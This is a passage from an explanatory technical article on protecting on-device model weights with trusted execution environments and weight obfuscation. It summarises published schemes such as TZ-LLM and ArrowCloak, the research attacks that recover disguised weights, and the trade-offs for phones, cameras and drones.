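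The other problem is speed, because phones normally give the ordinary operating system control of the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for running neural networks. *TZ-LLM* reports that Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt when it ran in TrustZone on the main processor alone. The test device's NPU can do this 12.5 times as fast.

DarkneTZ, an early design, put only selected layers in TrustZone. Oesch and colleagues report that this made membership inference harder but left the other layers exposed. If a company fine-tunes a public 12-layer model and hides the last two layers, a thief can copy the ten exposed layers, take the last two from the public model and train the combination briefly. This training may need very little data because the public layers are already similar to the hidden ones.

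TEESlice, a later design, separates the public and private parts before training. The public parts run outside the TEE, where a thief gains little by copying them, and the parts that learn from private data run inside. This divides the model better, but the company has to change the model's structure and training, so it can't simply apply TEESlice to a finished model.

### Running a whole language model in TrustZone

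*TZ-LLM* (2025) puts the entire model inside the trusted hardware. The tests ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, 16 GB of memory and an NPU capable of up to six trillion operations a second. They covered four models with 8-bit weights: TinyLlama-1.1B (1.0 GB), Qwen2.5-3B (3.3 GB), Phi-3-3.8B (3.7 GB) and Llama-3-8B (7.9 GB).

*TZ-LLM* describes a system that takes memory from the ordinary operating system when the user sends a prompt and can return it afterwards. Preparing the model one step at a time would delay Llama-3-8B's first token by 11.6 seconds, because the device has to start the software, clear the memory, read the encrypted weights from storage and decrypt them. The system does much of this work in parallel. A language model normally uses its layers in the same order, so the device can load and decrypt later layers while it calculates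 with earlier ones. It can also keep the first few layers in secure memory between prompts.

The ordinary operating system and the TEE take turns using the NPU. The NPU's normal driver depends on more than 60,000 lines of code, and any flaw in them could endanger the TEE if the driver ran inside it. The design therefore leaves this driver outside to manage the queue of jobs and puts about 1,000 lines of code in the TEE to run the secure ones. Before each secure job, the TEE blocks the ordinary system's access to the NPU, waits for any unfinished job to end, and only then lets the NPU read the weights.

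The table shows the results on three sets of realistic tasks.

| *TZ-LLM* compared with | Time to the first token | Speed after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple TEE version without the NPU | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| No protection, weights loaded from storage | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| No protection, weights already in memory | 8.1% to 21.2% longer on two sets; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third, which has short prompts | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

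The second row is probably the fairest comparison for a phone, which can't keep a large model in memory all day. If an unprotected model took four seconds to produce its first token, protection would add 0.2 to 1.1 seconds. But all the weights stay in secure memory while the model generates its answer, so Llama-3-8B still takes up about half of this device's memory until it finishes. Another program ran up to 6.7% slower while the model processed a prompt.

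The speeds come from one board, and the method would suit some models less well. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but *TZ-LLM* loads them all. Still, the results show that a device can run a fairly large language model inside a TEE at a tolerable speed.

### Could another processor work with disguised weights?

Other designers keep only a small amount of work in the TEE. They disguise the weights, let an ordinary graphics processor do the heavy multiplication, and have the TEE correct the result. Without the disguise, the graphics processor could read the weights, as it can in Slalom, an earlier design that has the TEE check the processor's calculations.

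A simple disguise changes the order and scale of a network's neurons. Take two layers:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

z = Vh + c

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons and D a diagonal matrix that multiplies each one by a positive number. The disguised weights are

W' = DPW, b' = DPb, V' = VPᵀD⁻¹

Scaling a number by a positive factor before ReLU has the same effect as scaling it afterwards, and reordering the neurons only changes where each result appears. The first layer therefore produces h' = DPh. In the next layer, D⁻¹ cancels the scaling and Pᵀ restores the order, so V'h' = Vh and the output is the same.

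For example, let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], b = 0, V = [1, 3], c = 0 and x = (1, 1). The first layer gives (3, 1), and the output is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Swapping the two neurons, then multiplying the first by 2 and the second by ½, gives W' = [[0, 2], [0.5, 1]] and V' = [1.5, 2]. The first layer now gives (2, 1.5), but the output is still 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.

A thief who copies both W' and V' has a working model and doesn't need to remove the disguise. Oesch and colleagues therefore suggest using these formulas to defend against attackers who measure a device's power use. If the device chose a new P and D each time it started, an attacker would find it harder to average many measurements of the same weights. Even then, the method doesn't hide whether a weight is positive or negative, rounding can change the output slightly, and the scaling doesn't work with some common alternatives to ReLU.

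To hide weights from a graphics processor, the TEE instead keeps P and D secret and reverses them itself. In the example, the graphics processor receives W' and returns (2, 1.5). The TEE divides these numbers by 2 and ½, swaps them and gets the correct (3, 1). A thief who sees only W' can't use it directly.

### Why does a public parent model give the weights away?

The disguise fails if the company made its private model by fine-tuning a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes each row of weights only a little, and scaling a row changes its length but not its direction.

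Suppose the public model's rows are (1, 1.9) and (0.1, 1). The thief compares them with the disguised rows, (0, 2) and (0.5, 1), using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows point the same way. The row (0, 2) scores 0.995 with (0.1, 1) and 0.885 with (1, 1.9), so it probably came from (0.1, 1). The row (0.5, 1) scores almost exactly 1 with (1, 1.9), so the thief now knows the original order. Shrinking (0, 2) to the length of (0.1, 1) gives about (0, 1.005), very close to the private row (0, 1). Real rows contain hundreds of numbers, and unrelated ones usually point in very different directions, so the correct matches are much easier to identify.

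In 2025, Wang and colleagues used this weakness to attack five published schemes, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Wang's group then proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which also adds a mask to each row. The masks differ in size but all lie along one direction, so the TEE can subtract their effect with little computation.

That shared direction is also a weakness. Suppose the private rows are (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 3), and the mask changes only the third number, giving (1, 2, 41) and (0, 1, −17). The third numbers now vary much more than the others, which reveals the mask's direction. A thief who ignores them still has (1, 2) and (0, 1) to compare with the public model. A real mask can point in any direction, but a standard calculation finds that direction.

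Liu and colleagues used this method on six fine-tuned models and recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order. For the three models that were classifiers, the copies gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack needed no queries or training data, and it took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a small language model.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that removing the mask was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers rewrote ArrowCloak to resemble Learning with Errors, but a proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

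Using more mask directions hides the weights better but increases the TEE's work. The copy of BERT-base agreed with the original 95.53% of the time with 64 directions and 48.05% with 512, which is about chance on this two-answer test. But at 512 directions, the TEE had to do about as much arithmetic as if it ran all the protected multiplications itself, so there was little reason to use the graphics processor.

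The attack also needs a public model that the protected model was trained from. When Liu and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 model using a separately trained GPT-2 as the reference, they recovered only 0.09% of the order. A company that trains its model from scratch and never publishes an early version would be safer from this attack, but many companies start from a public model.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that the problem extends well beyond ArrowCloak. They showed that seven published schemes use combinations of reordering, scaling, masks on a few weights and masks with a few shared directions. They then attacked five of the schemes and a combination of all four techniques. The table gives the accuracy of the thief's model, averaged over ten model-task pairs. In every case, the thief could also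 train on up to 1% as much data as the owner used.

| What the thief starts with | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The private weights without a disguise | 91.11% |
| ArrowCloak's disguised weights, after the attack | 90.33% |
| Weights disguised with all four techniques, after the attack | 89.97% |
| The public model only | 62.51% |
| ArrowCloak's disguised weights, without the attack | 40.97% |

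Many designers change the masks on the weights regularly so that a thief can't collect many observations of the same mask. Zhou and colleagues found that this can make the theft easier. With four or more masked versions of the same layer, their attack can separate the changing masks from the constant weights.

They also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes rows together. It reduced the thief's average accuracy to 62.23%, about the same as starting from the public model. But they tested it only against the attack they had designed for the older schemes, and they don't claim it is generally secure. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed for, but other researchers broke it about a year later.

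Disguising the weights may not save much time either. In a prototype by Zhou and colleagues, one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise, but the graphics processor was calculating for less than five milliseconds. The TEE's work and moving data in and out took almost all the rest. A commercial version would probably be faster, since the prototype used Python in the TEE, but it would still have to move the data.

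### Does MirageNet hide the directions?

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposed another way to counter direction matching in January, before these two attacks. The scheme protects the kernels (small grids of weights) in convolutional networks, a common type of image model. It subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles everything. The graphics processor applies all the kernels to the picture, and the TEE uses the secret combination to reconstruct the correct result.

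Zheng and colleagues assume that the TEE is perfectly secure and that the thief sees everything outside it and has up to 10% of the training data. In their tests, the thief's model was on average only 56% as accurate as one built without the disguised weights. This doesn't show that the scheme is better than hiding the weights completely, because a thief who did so badly could ignore the disguised weights and build a model without them.

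With the scheme, the TEE and graphics processor handled about 71% as many pictures per second as without it. That figure comes only from AlexNet, an old and fairly small network. The scheme does not yet cover the attention layers in language models. The paper is also unfinished, and its summary still has a note to replace a claimed 16% saving with the real figure.

The published algorithm may have a more basic weakness, because it subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer. If two weights are 7 and 4 and the scheme subtracts 5 from each, they become 2 and −1, which still differ by 3. A thief could therefore try to match the differences between kernels with those in the public model. Zheng and colleagues don't report testing such an attack, and neither Liu's group nor Zhou's tested Zheng's scheme.

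### Which attacks do these designs leave out?

Keeping the whole model inside the TEE avoids the problem of disguised weights, but the TEE itself may fail. Most processors let software change their speed and voltage to save power. If an attacker sets either outside its safe range, the processor can make mistakes, including in its secure state, and the wrong results may reveal a secret key. CLKSCREW broke TrustZone this way, and Plundervolt broke SGX, Intel's TEE. Oesch and colleagues describe these as historical results on particular processors. But both attacks used the processor's own power controls, so an A2 attacker might not need to touch the device.

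*TZ-LLM* excludes side channels and physical attacks on memory from its threat model. The ordinary operating system can still see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the architecture but not the weights. According to the paper, no side-channel attack was known to have stolen a language model's weights from a device. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers have already recovered weights from small image models on edge computers by measuring the computers' emissions.

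Physical access to memory is a greater worry. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on server TEEs from Intel and AMD, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They placed an adapter between the memory and the rest of the computer to watch or redirect the data passing through, using parts that cost from about $50 to just under $1,000. These servers encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an attacker can recognise repeats. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to recover keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and a model's owner may then send it the weights.

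The adapters were designed for servers, whose memory comes in removable modules. Phone memory is usually soldered in place or stacked on the processor, so connecting to it is harder. But TrustZone doesn't itself encrypt memory, so unless the device encrypts it separately, an attacker who connects to the memory can read the weights directly, without the methods used on the servers. The attestation problem also applies to edge devices, because a server can't trust reports from a device whose signing key has leaked.

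### Is it worth the cost on a phone, a camera or a drone?

On a **phone**, the likely thief is a customer who has taken control of the operating system, and a TEE is well suited to stopping such a thief. The *TZ-LLM* results suggest that this protection adds a modest delay and temporarily uses a lot of memory, which is probably worthwhile for a valuable private model. The app's developer usually can't set it up alone, though. *TZ-LLM* needed changes to the operating system, the TEE and the NPU driver, which the phone's maker would have to provide. A developer without that help may do better to keep the most valuable model on a server.

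A **security camera** typically runs a much smaller model. A 20 MB model is about 0.25% of the size of the Llama model in the *TZ-LLM* tests, so a maker that chooses a suitable processor could put all of it in the TEE. The cheapest cameras may not have a TEE. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the smallest processors can't handle strong defences such as masking, but they can use secure boot and block outsiders from reading their memory. These measures make it harder for an attacker to replace the camera's software, so they are worth having even if the model isn't secret. Hiding the weights is much less useful if the model is a lightly tuned public one, since an attacker can download a closely related model and use it to prepare pictures that mislead the camera.

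A **drone that may be captured** needs the most protection but can spare little power or weight for it. Whoever finds it has A3 access at once and may be able to send it to a laboratory. A TEE helps against software attacks but isn't enough here. One defence against power measurements is masking, which splits each secret number into random parts, such as 7 into 3 and 4, so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural networks with an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times, measured as chip area multiplied by running time. On a drone, that could mean a larger chip, slower decisions or a shorter flight.

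The owner can also load the decryption key just before take-off and keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the drone crashes and switches off, the finder gets only an encrypted model, unless they read the memory before its contents fade. But the drone also loses the key if its power fails briefly in flight, and then it can't restart the model until it contacts its owner. If someone captures the drone while it is still running, the key is still in memory. The owner should therefore avoid loading any model whose loss would endanger the rest of the fleet.
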